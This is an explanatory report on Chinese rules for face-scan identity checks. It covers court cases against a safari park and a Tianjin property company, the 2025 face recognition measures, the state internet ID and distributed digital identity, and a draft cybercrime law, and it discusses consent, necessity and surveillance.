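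Guo thought the court had avoided deciding whether the face scan was legitimate and necessary because a ruling might affect many businesses. He said that he and the park had both told the judges he had consented to face entry, and that only the court denied it. Without consent, the judges did not need to rule on that question, though Guo could not show that this was their motive.

### What makes a scan necessary?

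Chinese law already allowed companies to collect personal information only where this was lawful, justified and necessary. The Hangzhou courts accepted that the park met this standard in principle, because fingerprint and face scans identify pass holders accurately and let them in faster.

Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, thinks that this makes the word "necessary" meaningless. In *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析*, an analysis of the two judgments, Lao (2022) relies on China's national standard for personal information, which defines necessary data as data directly linked to a product's function, meaning that the function cannot work without it. An annual pass lets its holder visit for a year, and it works without a face scan because an employee can check an identity card at the gate. If speed were enough, almost any scan would count as necessary, because a scan is nearly always quicker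 than an employee.

The courts also said Guo still had a choice because he could buy single tickets. These cost 220 yuan each, so a couple would have spent more than their annual pass cost by the fourth visit. Lao argues that an alternative has to be comparable to count as a choice.

Lao also objected that the courts treated customers' cooperation as valid consent even though the park had not warned them of the risks. She thought the park should have had to prove that it was keeping the data safe, but the courts expected Guo to prove that it had mishandled his data. They also would not let a third party witness the deletion, so Guo had to take the park's word for it. Lao expected companies to conclude that breaking the rules would cost them little, since few customers sue and a company that loses only has to delete some data and pay modest compensation. Guo's case supports her, as he received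 1,038 yuan after almost eighteen months of litigation.

China Justice Observer views the case more favourably, as proof that judges will test whether a business needs the data even when a customer has consented. This is true of the fingerprints, which the park had to delete even though Guo had agreed to give them. But the appeal court applied the test more strictly to keeping data than to collecting it.

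People have practical reasons to care about the collection of face scans. In 2020, police in Guangxi arrested an estate agent suspected of stealing more than 10 million yuan from homeowners, according to Sixth Tone. The agent allegedly scanned their faces to unlock their accounts on a government-run property app.

### At the housing gate

The Supreme People's Court gave people in Guo's position more protection than the Hangzhou judges had. Its rules for civil cases about face recognition took effect on 1 August 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law* (2021). A business that breaks the law by scanning faces in a hotel, shopping mall, bank or station infringes people's personality rights, which protect privacy and dignity under Chinese civil law. An organisation also infringes these rights if it hides its rules for handling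 face data, fails to get consent when required, or lets the data leak.

The rules also let a customer ask a court to strike out a standard clause that gives a company permanent, irrevocable and transferable rights over face data, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Imposes Stricter Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). But an organisation is not liable if it handles face data to protect public security, to respond to a health emergency, or within reasonable limits that the person agreed to.

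Under Article 10, if a property manager makes face recognition the only way to enter and a resident objects, the court must support the resident's request for another reasonable method.

Gu Cheng, a resident of a large complex in Tianjin, used this article against his property company. He had let the company take his face data when he moved in but later objected several times to having no other way through the gate. The first court rejected his claim, accepting that the scans helped to control Covid-19 and noting that he had not proved a leak. Tianjin's First Intermediate People's Court (2022) overturned this in *顾城、兰州城关物业服务集团有限公司等民事二审民事判决书*. It gave the company's local branch five days to delete his face data and provide another way to enter, and ordered it to pay his 6,200 yuan in legal fees under Article 8 of the rules.

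The company had argued that the owners' committee approved the system. The judges held that this approval did not entitle the company to deny another way in to a resident who objected. The company also said that pandemic rules required the scans, but it produced no evidence of this. It did not have to identify Gu by his face, and it could have given him a key card or had a guard let him in.

Gu's neighbours could go on using the gate after the judgment, which did not ban it. The court found that the company had installed it lawfully, with residents' agreement, and that it had been useful during the pandemic.

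Some residents get a choice without suing. Lao, a law professor, protested to the managers of her compound in 2020 about a planned face-scanning system, and they eventually let homeowners choose how to enter, according to VICE. But most residents don't have her legal expertise. *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法* (2025), a *People's Daily* report reprinted in a local paper, still listed gates that open only with a face scan among the public's complaints in April 2025, nearly four years after the court's rules took effect.

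### When a company can do without consent

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, covers far more than civil lawsuits. Its main tests are in Articles 6 and 28, as translated in Creemers and Webster (2021), *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Article 6 requires organisations to use the method that affects people least and to collect no more than they need. Article 28 classes biometric data as sensitive, so an organisation needs a specific purpose, a real need and strict protection before it may handle face data.

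Under Article 29, a company must also get "separate consent", meaning agreement to that specific use rather than to a long list of terms. People can withdraw their consent under Article 15. Under Article 16, a company may not refuse to serve someone who withholds consent, unless the data is necessary for the service.

On these articles alone, Li Na could refuse most face scans. But Article 13 lists situations in which an organisation does not need consent, including where handling the data is "necessary to fulfill statutory duties and responsibilities or statutory obligations". Article 29 makes no exception for such cases, so it could be read strictly as requiring separate consent for every face scan. Article 6 of the 2025 face recognition measures supports the opposite reading, because it requires separate consent only where an organisation relies on consent to handle the data.

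A company can turn a duty to verify identity into a duty to scan faces. The law requires it to know who its customer is, and the company says that only a face scan can establish this reliably. It concludes that the scan is necessary to meet a legal obligation and that the customer's consent does not matter. This argument depends on the claim that only a face scan is reliable, which does not come from the law. If an employee with a card reader could verify the customer's identity, the company has no legal duty to scan her face.

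Article 26 allows cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and it bars using the pictures for any other purpose without separate consent. Li Na cannot opt out of these cameras by asking for an alternative.

### The 2025 measures

The CAC and the MPS turned these principles into more detailed rules, which took effect on 1 June 2025. Under Article 10, the most important for someone who wants to refuse, an organisation may not use face recognition as the sole means of verification if another method can "achieve the same purpose or meet equivalent business requirements" (*Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*, 2025, translated by CSET). It must offer "reasonable, convenient, and fast alternatives" to people who do not consent. Article 12 forbids organisations to mislead or coerce people into a scan by telling them it is needed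 to process their business or improve service.

Regulators had considered a stronger rule. The August 2023 draft, which Akin Gump's *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Draft Policy on Facial Recognition* (2023) summarises, would have had organisations choose "non-biometric" alternatives first. The final text lets a company put the face scan first and keep another method, which can be a fingerprint scan, as a backup.

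Other articles limit what happens to the picture:

- **Storage (Article 8).** Face data must stay inside the scanning device and not travel over the internet, unless a law or administrative regulation allows it or the person gives separate consent. The organisation may keep it only for as long as its purpose requires.
- **Assessment (Article 9).** Before it starts, the organisation must assess whether the scan is lawful and necessary and what a leak could do. It keeps the report for at least three years.
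- **Filing (Article 15).** An organisation that holds the faces of 100,000 people has 30 working days to file with the CAC's provincial office or a higher one. It submits its purpose, the number of faces, its security measures and its assessment.

Consent weakens the storage rule for remote checks. An app that compares Li Na's face with the official portrait usually has to send her picture elsewhere, so it asks for her separate consent, and she gives up the rule's protection by ticking a box. Filing lets the regulator see who holds large collections of face data, but it does not give anyone a choice at the gate. A compound with 5,000 residents and its own system would be too small to have to file. The measures also exempt research and algorithm training entirely.

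The CAC said that it was responding to growing public concern about privacy and that organisations should not force people to verify themselves by face, according to Baptista of Reuters. China Daily's *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025), carried on the central government's website, stressed that anyone using the technology must need it and must apply it in the least intrusive way. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) found that the CAC had changed the draft partly to avoid "excessive regulatory restraints" on the industry. That aim is reasonable if people who like face scans can keep using them and everybody else has a real alternative, so the case for it depends on how well Article 10 works.

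### Locked out of an app

Suppose Li Na's video app locks her account after somebody logs in from an unfamiliar city, and asks for a face scan to unlock it. The Cybersecurity Law requires the app to verify her identity, which it has already done through her registered phone number, but it does not require a face scan. She could also cite the Supreme People's Court's rules, under which software operators violate users' rights if they force them to hand over face data, according to China Daily's *New rules to curb misuse of facial recognition tech* (2021).

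The company would probably rely on the words "same purpose" in Article 10 and argue that a text-message code does not do what a face scan does, because a thief who has Li Na's phone would receive the code. This is a fair point about codes, but the company could instead have an employee check her documents or verify her identity through the state's internet ID.

Article 10 is less clear about cases where no other method is as good as a face scan. A company could argue that the whole article applies only where an equivalent exists. Li Na could reply that the sentence about people who do not consent stands on its own and contains no such condition. The wording allows both readings, but hers fits better with Article 12, because a scan with no alternative is close to coercion.

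China Merchants Bank's credit card centre (2025) sets out its face-scan terms in the *招商银行信用卡中心人脸识别服务用户授权书*, dated 14 November 2025. It may ask for a scan on occasions that include logging in, applying for a card, changing personal details, transferring money and redeeming rewards. The bank gives security, legal requirements, business management and risk control as possible reasons, and it tells customers who disagree with any of the terms not to continue.

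Those terms comply with Article 10 only if a customer who refuses the scan can finish the same business in another convenient way. A bank has a strong case for a careful check before a large transfer, when an impostor could empty the account. It is much harder to justify requiring a face scan to redeem reward points.

### Buying a SIM card

Unlike a property manager, a phone company is legally required to identify its customers. It is also under instruction from its regulator, MIIT, whose September 2019 notice mentions face scans. A customer who refuses a scan is asking the company to disobey that notice, and the company risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan under the anti-fraud law if it fails to register people properly.

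A customer can still hold the company to other rules. It must explain the purpose of the scan and how long it will keep her data. It may not use a registration photo to analyse her shopping habits, because the real-name duty does not cover that. Article 5 of the 2025 measures also requires it to follow national rules on accessibility for older and disabled people, which ought to help the elderly customers who could not read digits aloud in Mandarin fast enough.

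Her strongest argument against the scan itself is that an employee in the shop can check her identity by reading the chip in her ID card and looking at her. The company would have to reply that it cannot trust its own shops to do this properly.

### Is a ministry notice enough to remove the choice?

In China, laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee rank above administrative regulations issued by the State Council. Ministry rules rank below both, and ministry notices rank lower still. The duty to identify phone customers is in a law, but the requirement to compare their faces is in a notice.

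Whether that is good enough depends on which protection the customer relies on, because the exceptions differ.

| Provision | What it gives the customer | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 44 | A right to refuse the handling of her data | Laws and administrative regulations |
| 2025 measures, Article 8 | Face data stays on the device | Laws and administrative regulations, or her separate consent |
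| 2025 measures, Article 10 | Another way to verify her identity | Other provisions of "the State" |

The last exception is the widest. CSET translates it as "other national regulations", but the Chinese text, *人脸识别技术应用安全管理办法* (2025), has 国家, "the State". Articles 5, 6 and 8 use the narrower phrase "laws and administrative regulations", but the drafters did not limit this exception that way. A notice from a national ministry could well count as a provision of the State, in which case Article 10 would not require the phone shop to offer an alternative.

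But the CAC and the MPS issued the measures as ministry-level rules, which cannot cancel a right in a law. Under China's Legislation Law, ministries may not reduce citizens' rights without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Article 44 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise, and the notice is neither.

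A phone company can reasonably reply that it does not need the notice to override anything, because Article 13 already lets it handle data without consent to meet a statutory obligation. The Cybersecurity Law creates that obligation, and the ministry has only specified how to meet it. Legislatures often leave technical details to ministries, and a phone company can hardly be expected to ignore its regulator.

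This reply brings the dispute back to whether the scan is necessary. A court that reasoned as the Hangzhou judges did would probably accept that a scan is more accurate than an employee and inquire no further, while a court that followed Lao would ask whether the phone company could verify the customer without her face. The notice is useful evidence of what the regulator thinks is necessary, but the regulator cannot make a scan necessary by declaring it so.

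If the company's system sends the customer's picture from the shop to a central server, Article 8 also requires either her separate consent or a law or administrative regulation that allows the transfer. Article 6 requires consent to be voluntary, which is hard to claim when she cannot get a phone number without consenting.

Neither Guo's case nor Gu's settles whether a phone customer can refuse a face scan, because no ministry had told the safari park or the property company to scan faces. The Tianjin judges expected the company to prove its claim of an official requirement, and a phone company could produce a ministry notice. A customer has a reasonable legal argument for refusing but little bargaining power in the shop, since she needs the number more than the shop needs her business. The State Council could remove most of the doubt by putting the face check into an administrative regulation,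 where the public could also see the reasons for it and any exceptions.

### Do companies offer another way?

Some businesses let people register without a face scan if they ask. After the appeal ruling in April 2021, a Sixth Tone reporter went to the safari park posing as a customer. An employee said that annual pass holders had to use face recognition, but answered "OK" when the reporter asked whether it was possible to register without a scan.

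Many people never try to refuse a face scan because they do not know they can. In the *People's Daily* report, Zhang Yong of East China University of Political Science and Law said people often lack the knowledge to judge the risks and some agree without much thought. The report added that in many places the operators of face-scanning equipment neither tell people about it nor ask for their consent. It described a home-renovation company whose cameras recognised customers entering its shops, so staff could learn which branches they had visited and how they had haggled. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua, said the company had clearly broken the Personal Information Protection Law's principle of informing people and getting their consent.

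Guo had concluded that private lawsuits were too difficult for ordinary people and that public prosecutors should bring cases on their behalf, since China has no American-style class actions. Prosecutors in the southern city of Jiangmen did so in March 2021, acting against housing compounds that had collected scans of residents' faces without explaining how they would store and use them.

Regulators have since prepared to check companies more systematically. In mid-2025 the CAC published its first list of items for inspecting businesses, with personal information as a main focus, and its Shanghai office explained how companies there should file their face recognition systems, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025). The documents that Article 15 requires would show an inspector how many faces a company holds and why it thinks it needs them. They do not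 have to include proof that customers who refuse a scan can still get served, so an inspector would have to check that by asking at the counter, as the reporter did.

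## Will a state-issued internet ID replace repeated face scans?

Someone who passes one face scan to get an internet ID can then prove her identity to hundreds of apps and websites without showing her face to each of them. But the ID is unlikely to end repeated scans, because a certificate on a phone does not show who is holding the phone. A draft law on cybercrime would also make companies check their users far more often, and it does not specify how.

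### From application to login

Li Na applies for the internet ID to avoid having other systems scan her face. The Ministry of Public Security's app reads her identity card's chip and scans her face, then she confirms a phone number and chooses a passcode. If she got that number at a shop after December 2019, the shop scanned her face too.

The face check comes from the app's design. The service's rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), known in English as the Measures, have sixteen articles and do not mention faces. They let anyone with a valid identity document apply, although a parent has to apply for a child under 14. Their open-ended list of documents includes resident identity cards, permits for people from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and foreigners' permanent residence cards. It does not name ordinary foreign passports, which are enough to buy a SIM card.

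Li Na receives a number and a certificate. The number (网号) is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to her legal identity without revealing it. The certificate (网证) contains the number and her identity details in coded form.

When a user picks the internet ID on a shopping app's login screen, the app connects to the state platform, which checks the user's certificate and returns the result. Zheng Fang, a Tsinghua professor quoted in the *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), describes this as one authentication for one use. A thief who copies the data from one login should not be able to use it for another.

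| Who | What they learn when she uses her phone number | What they learn when she uses the internet ID |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping app | Her phone number, plus her name and identity number if it asks for them | Whether she passed, and a code in place of her name and identity number |
| Phone company | Her name, identity number and phone number, from registration | Nothing new |
| Police ministry | Nothing at the time, but it can ask the companies later | Whose certificate it checked, and presumably when and for which app |

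The last entry is partly an inference, because the Measures do not list what the state platform records about each login. But the platform has to identify a certificate's holder to check it, and it can probably identify which service requested the check, since each service has to connect to it.

### Twenty years of police identity checks

The design resembles ID5, a service run by the police contractor GZT, which also gave websites a code in place of a user's details. The main differences are that the state now runs the service and that applicants have to show their ID card and face. ID5 accepted anyone who knew a matching name and ID number.

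The legal basis dates from the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, which committed the state to a "trusted identity strategy" and to mutual recognition among electronic identity systems. The law firm Han Kun notes that in 2021 the Personal Information Protection Law gave the CAC the similar task of supporting secure and convenient electronic identification.

The police ministry released a test version of its app in June 2023. Public consultation on the rules began on 26 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted Measures for Administration of National Network Identity Authentication*. The plan caused considerable argument. Within a week, 67 apps were trying out the system. The ministry, the CAC and four other departments adopted the final Measures on 19 May 2025, which took effect on 15 July.

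In May 2025 the service had 6 million users and had carried out 12.5 million authentications, according to Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025). By July 2026 there were 40 million users and 280 million authentications, according to 法治日报 (*Legal Daily*)'s *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 全国已有4000万人申领国家网络身份证* (2026). More than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites had connected to the service.

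Use of the internet ID has grown fast from a low base. About 3 percent of China's population has one, and holders have averaged seven authentications each. China Mobile's phone-number service handled more than four times the internet ID's total number of authentications in a single day in June 2019. People had downloaded the internet ID app 90 million times, so many of them either installed it more than once or never finished applying.

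### Do platforms collect less?

The ministry sums up the benefit in a phrase that means "real name, but name not shown". The platform knows that a real, registered person is behind the account, but it doesn't get her name or identity number, so it can't leak or sell them.

The internet ID could help protect travellers from fraud. Swindlers who know a passenger's name and flight can pose as the airline and offer a refund or a new booking. Travellers on some airlines can now buy tickets with the internet ID instead of typing in their identity details, which leaves fewer copies of those details to steal. A ticketing service in Jingdezhen lets visitors book and enter without giving their names.

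The Measures support the claim, with some gaps. Under Article 7, once a user has passed the check, an internet platform may not also ask for her identity details in plain text unless laws or administrative regulations require them or she agrees to provide them. Article 8 requires the state platform to return only the result of the check when the internet platform has no need to keep her document details. If a law requires the internet platform to keep them, the state platform can supply them if she gives authorisation or separate consent.

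A platform could often use the exception for users who agree, for example by offering a discount to those who fill in their details. The Measures also don't require platforms to delete names and numbers they already hold. A user who switches to the internet ID after ten years on Weibo may therefore gain little, because Weibo can keep her phone number and anything else it has lawfully collected.

It is less clear that platforms will collect fewer face scans. Article 7 covers "plain-text identity information", and the Measures do not specify whether a picture of a face counts. A platform could argue that it does not, and ask Li Na for a face scan after she has passed the internet ID check. She would then have to rely on the data protection rules that entitle many users to another method of verification.

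Article 10 allows a more limited check, in which the state platform may tell a service that a user is a minor or an elderly person so that the service can meet its legal duties. That is nearly all a game company needs to know about a player. But a child who borrows a parent's phone and knows the passcode could still play as an adult, which is the problem that led game companies to consider face scans.

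The ministry says China Unicom and China Mobile accept the internet ID in their apps and in some shops. It has not explained whether new customers can use it to buy a SIM card or, if so, whether they could skip the portrait comparison. Phone companies also have to record the number of each customer's identity document, so a "pass" result alone would not be enough.

### What the state could see

Critics object that the details platforms no longer see now pass through a single state body. The police already had Li Na's name, number and portrait, but the internet ID could let them learn much more about which services she uses.

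Investigators now usually start with a suspicious post and trace it to a person through the platform and the phone company. To find all the accounts of someone they already suspect, they have to ask each platform whether it has a user with that person's phone number. If the state ID platform keeps a log of logins, investigators could find many of a suspect's accounts in one place, including some on services they would not have thought to ask. The log would not contain the suspect's posts or messages, which investigators would still have to get from the individual platforms.

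Under Article 9, the state platform may collect only the data it needs to verify identity and may not use it for anything else without the person's separate consent. It must also delete a user's data when she asks or when the law requires it. But the ban on other uses has an exception for laws and administrative regulations, and the Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to help the police investigate crimes. The exception therefore covers police use of the data, which is what worries critics most.

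Users also may not learn what happens to their data. Article 11 requires the platform to tell them how it will use their information and how long it will keep it, unless a law or administrative regulation requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary. Under Article 14, the Ministry of Public Security and the CAC punish violations, so the ministry would help enforce the limits on its own service. The Measures do not provide for an independent body to inspect the logs.

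Companies might also be able to work out which users they share. The Measures do not require the service to give each platform a different code for the same person. If a bank and a dating app received the same code for Li Na, they could tell that she was a customer of both without knowing her name. Article 8 forbids platforms to pass on such data without her separate consent, but giving each platform a different code would be a more reliable safeguard.

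The evidence indicates that the system would make it easier for the police to use login records to track critics, and that the rules do not clearly prevent this. It does not show that the police are doing so.

### How voluntary is it?

Article 4 makes applying for the internet ID voluntary. Article 6 requires government departments and important industries to keep existing or other lawful ways to verify identity, and Article 7 requires platforms to give equal service to people who use another method. Only 40 million people hold the ID, so a large platform that accepted only this ID would lose most of its users.

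Article 14 penalizes violations of Article 7, so a platform that treats other users worse can be punished. But it does not list Article 6, so an official who removes every other option from a government app could be punished only for neglecting or abusing his duties.

In August 2024, during the trial, users of the Anhui provincial government's app could no longer log in with Alipay. The login page offered the internet ID and an electronic social security card. After complaints, the operator said that evening that it was upgrading the login system and would restore the missing method. The present Measures might still allow such a removal, because Article 6 requires another method but not the one people are used to.

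Official policy also favours the service. In a statement marking the first year of the Measures (2026), the ministry counted 25 laws, regulations and policy documents with clauses on the service. Eight of these, issued in the past year, mention it or encourage people to use it first. Registration systems for civil service and other public exams are gradually connecting to it, partly to stop candidates from paying someone else to sit the exam. Zheng expects the internet ID to work eventually wherever people now show an identity card.

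Price could affect adoption of the internet ID as much as policy does. The service is free for the organisations that use it, while a commercial face check against official records costs about one yuan. A company with millions of users therefore has a good reason to put the internet ID at the top of its login page and make the alternative slower. Almost everyone could end up using the ID even if no rule requires it.

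### A second digital identity from March 2027

The CAC and ten other bodies have since created another system, the "distributed digital identity". The CAC published draft rules on 18 June 2026 and asked for comments within a month, according to USITO (2026), which represents American technology companies in China. The final rules, *分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定* (2026), are dated 13 November and will take effect on 1 March 2027.

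A holder gets an identifier and two linked digital keys. She keeps the private key, and others use the public key to check that a message or login came from her. Organisations can also issue her digitally signed credentials. A university might certify her degree, and an employer could then check the university's signature without phoning it. The rules let her show only part of a credential. The official announcement (2026) presents this as a cheaper way for different industries and platforms to recognise the same identity. Tencent and Huawei already sold similar technology.

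The system runs on a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations share and whose records are very hard to alter. An organisation authorised by the CAC will operate it, but the rules do not name one. Control of the system is more centralised than the technology. The operator keeps the directory of identifiers, approves the organisations that issue credentials, and can review what people use the credentials for. Every participant has to use the service the CAC has authorised.

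Registration is voluntary. The Ministry of Public Security will verify individuals in mainland China through the internet ID "and other channels". The rules don't mention faces, but someone who applies with an internet ID will already have had their face scanned to get it. Foreign permanent residents and people from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan can apply with their own documents, which the police or the immigration authority will check.

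The rules encourage, but do not require, links to:

- logins on devices and online platforms
- the digital yuan, the central bank's electronic currency
- tax and customs services
- transport tickets and documents
- bidding for public contracts
- AI agents, which would carry identifiers of their own.

Chinese Human Rights Defenders, in *China* (2026), argue that these links could help the authorities match someone's financial records with their travel and online activity. They point out that the identifiers are permanent and the rules do not set up independent oversight.

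The criticism is stronger for online activity than for other activity. The authorities can already match Li Na's tax and travel records using her identity number, which she keeps for life. Most of her online accounts are linked to that number only indirectly, through her phone. Logging in with a permanent identifier would remove that step.

Article 38 partly addresses the concern. It forbids digital identity providers from linking a person's identifier with her other accounts unnecessarily. If their business requires a link, they must explain it and get her consent. They may not use records of identity checks to profile people or target advertisements. But the article on the ledger's operator contains no equivalent ban. The operator must still follow the general data protection laws, which include exceptions for the state.

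The rules do not specify what the ledger will hold. If it contains only identifiers and public keys, a permanent record is fairly harmless. If it also records each time someone checks a credential, it could become a lasting history of where Li Na has worked, travelled and spent money.

### From one check to many

In January 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, that would require companies to keep checking people's identities. At present, phone customers normally have one face scan, when they buy a SIM card.

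| When the check happens | Rule | Method it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A customer buys a SIM card in a shop | MIIT notice, in force since December 2019 | Portrait comparison |
| A phone line shows signs of fraud | Anti-fraud law, Article 11 | None specified |
| A phone line, bank account or online account shows unusual activity | Draft law, Article 16 | None specified |
| The authorities want more checks in a high-crime area or period | Draft law, Article 16 | None specified |
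| A regulator considers a line or account at risk of use in cybercrime | Draft law, Article 17 | The internet ID "and other means" |

Article 16 requires phone companies, banks, payment companies and online services to set up "dynamic" identity checks. A company that cuts someone off after a failed check must look into any objection promptly.

The draft does not define a high-crime area. A person who lives in a county known for phone scams could face more checks than someone in the next county, even if neither has done anything suspicious.

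These checks apply to the person using the line or account, who may not be the person who registered it. A mother who lends her son a SIM card would not break the draft law unless she knew he was using it for crime. But if the company asked for a face scan, the son's face would not match his mother's portrait, and he could lose his phone service. She could do the scan for him, but then it would not verify who was using the line. She could also transfer the line to his name.

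Repeated scans would also produce more mistakes. If each round of scans wrongly rejected 3,000 of every million honest customers, as in the earlier made-up example, monthly scans would produce about 36,000 wrong rejections per million customers in a year. Many would affect the same people, such as those with outdated card photos, and each rejection could interrupt a service they already relied on.

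Articles 11 to 13 deal with people who get around registration. Article 11 forbids people to use forged documents or false details to register SIM cards or open bank or payment accounts. They also may not sell or rent out bank and payment accounts, or sell or rent out SIM cards without formally transferring them. The article also bans illegal trade in foreign SIM cards. This might affect mainland residents who use Hong Kong cards to avoid censorship, but the draft does not specify when buying one is illegal.

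Article 12 applies similar rules to online accounts. People may not register with false information, impersonate someone else or use another person's phone number without permission. They also need a good reason to hold large numbers of accounts registered by others. Article 13 covers internet and phone lines, including cases where someone moves a line to a different address without updating its registration.

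Under Article 57, the police would confiscate any profits and fine the offender up to ten times that amount. Someone who made less than 20,000 yuan, or nothing, could be fined up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Offenders could be detained for up to 15 days in serious cases, and the authorities could have companies restrict their future accounts.

Those penalties are similar to those for trading SIM cards under the anti-fraud law, but the draft would also apply them to anyone who opens an account under a false identity, even if she cheats nobody. A clerk who registers under a false identity to report her boss for taking bribes could be fined or detained for the registration alone. Until now, the real-name rules for online speech have mostly punished platforms.

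The draft is not close to becoming law. The police ministry wrote it, and the State Council still has to submit it to the legislature. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* shows that every annual legislative plan from 2021 to 2025 included it as a backup project. The bills announced for the Standing Committee's sessions in August 2026 and at the end of October did not include it.

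The draft does not mention faces, so if it passes in this form, companies will have to choose how to carry out the checks. A company that fails to verify its users could be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $740,000) in serious cases, but the draft contains no specific penalty for checking people too often. Companies would therefore have a reason to check more than they need to, and data protection law would be the main restraint.

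The internet ID would be an obvious choice because it is free and the draft promotes it. Article 17 lets regulators ask for checks through the service, but also allows "other means" for people who do not have an internet ID. But a passcode only shows that someone knows it. If Li Na had rented out her account, she could give the renter the code or confirm each request herself from another city.

A company that wants to know who is using an account at a given moment would still have a reason to ask for a face scan. It could scan the user's face itself, or the police ministry's app could do so before approving a request. If the app did it, the company would not receive the user's picture, but she would still have to scan her face, and the ministry would check it.
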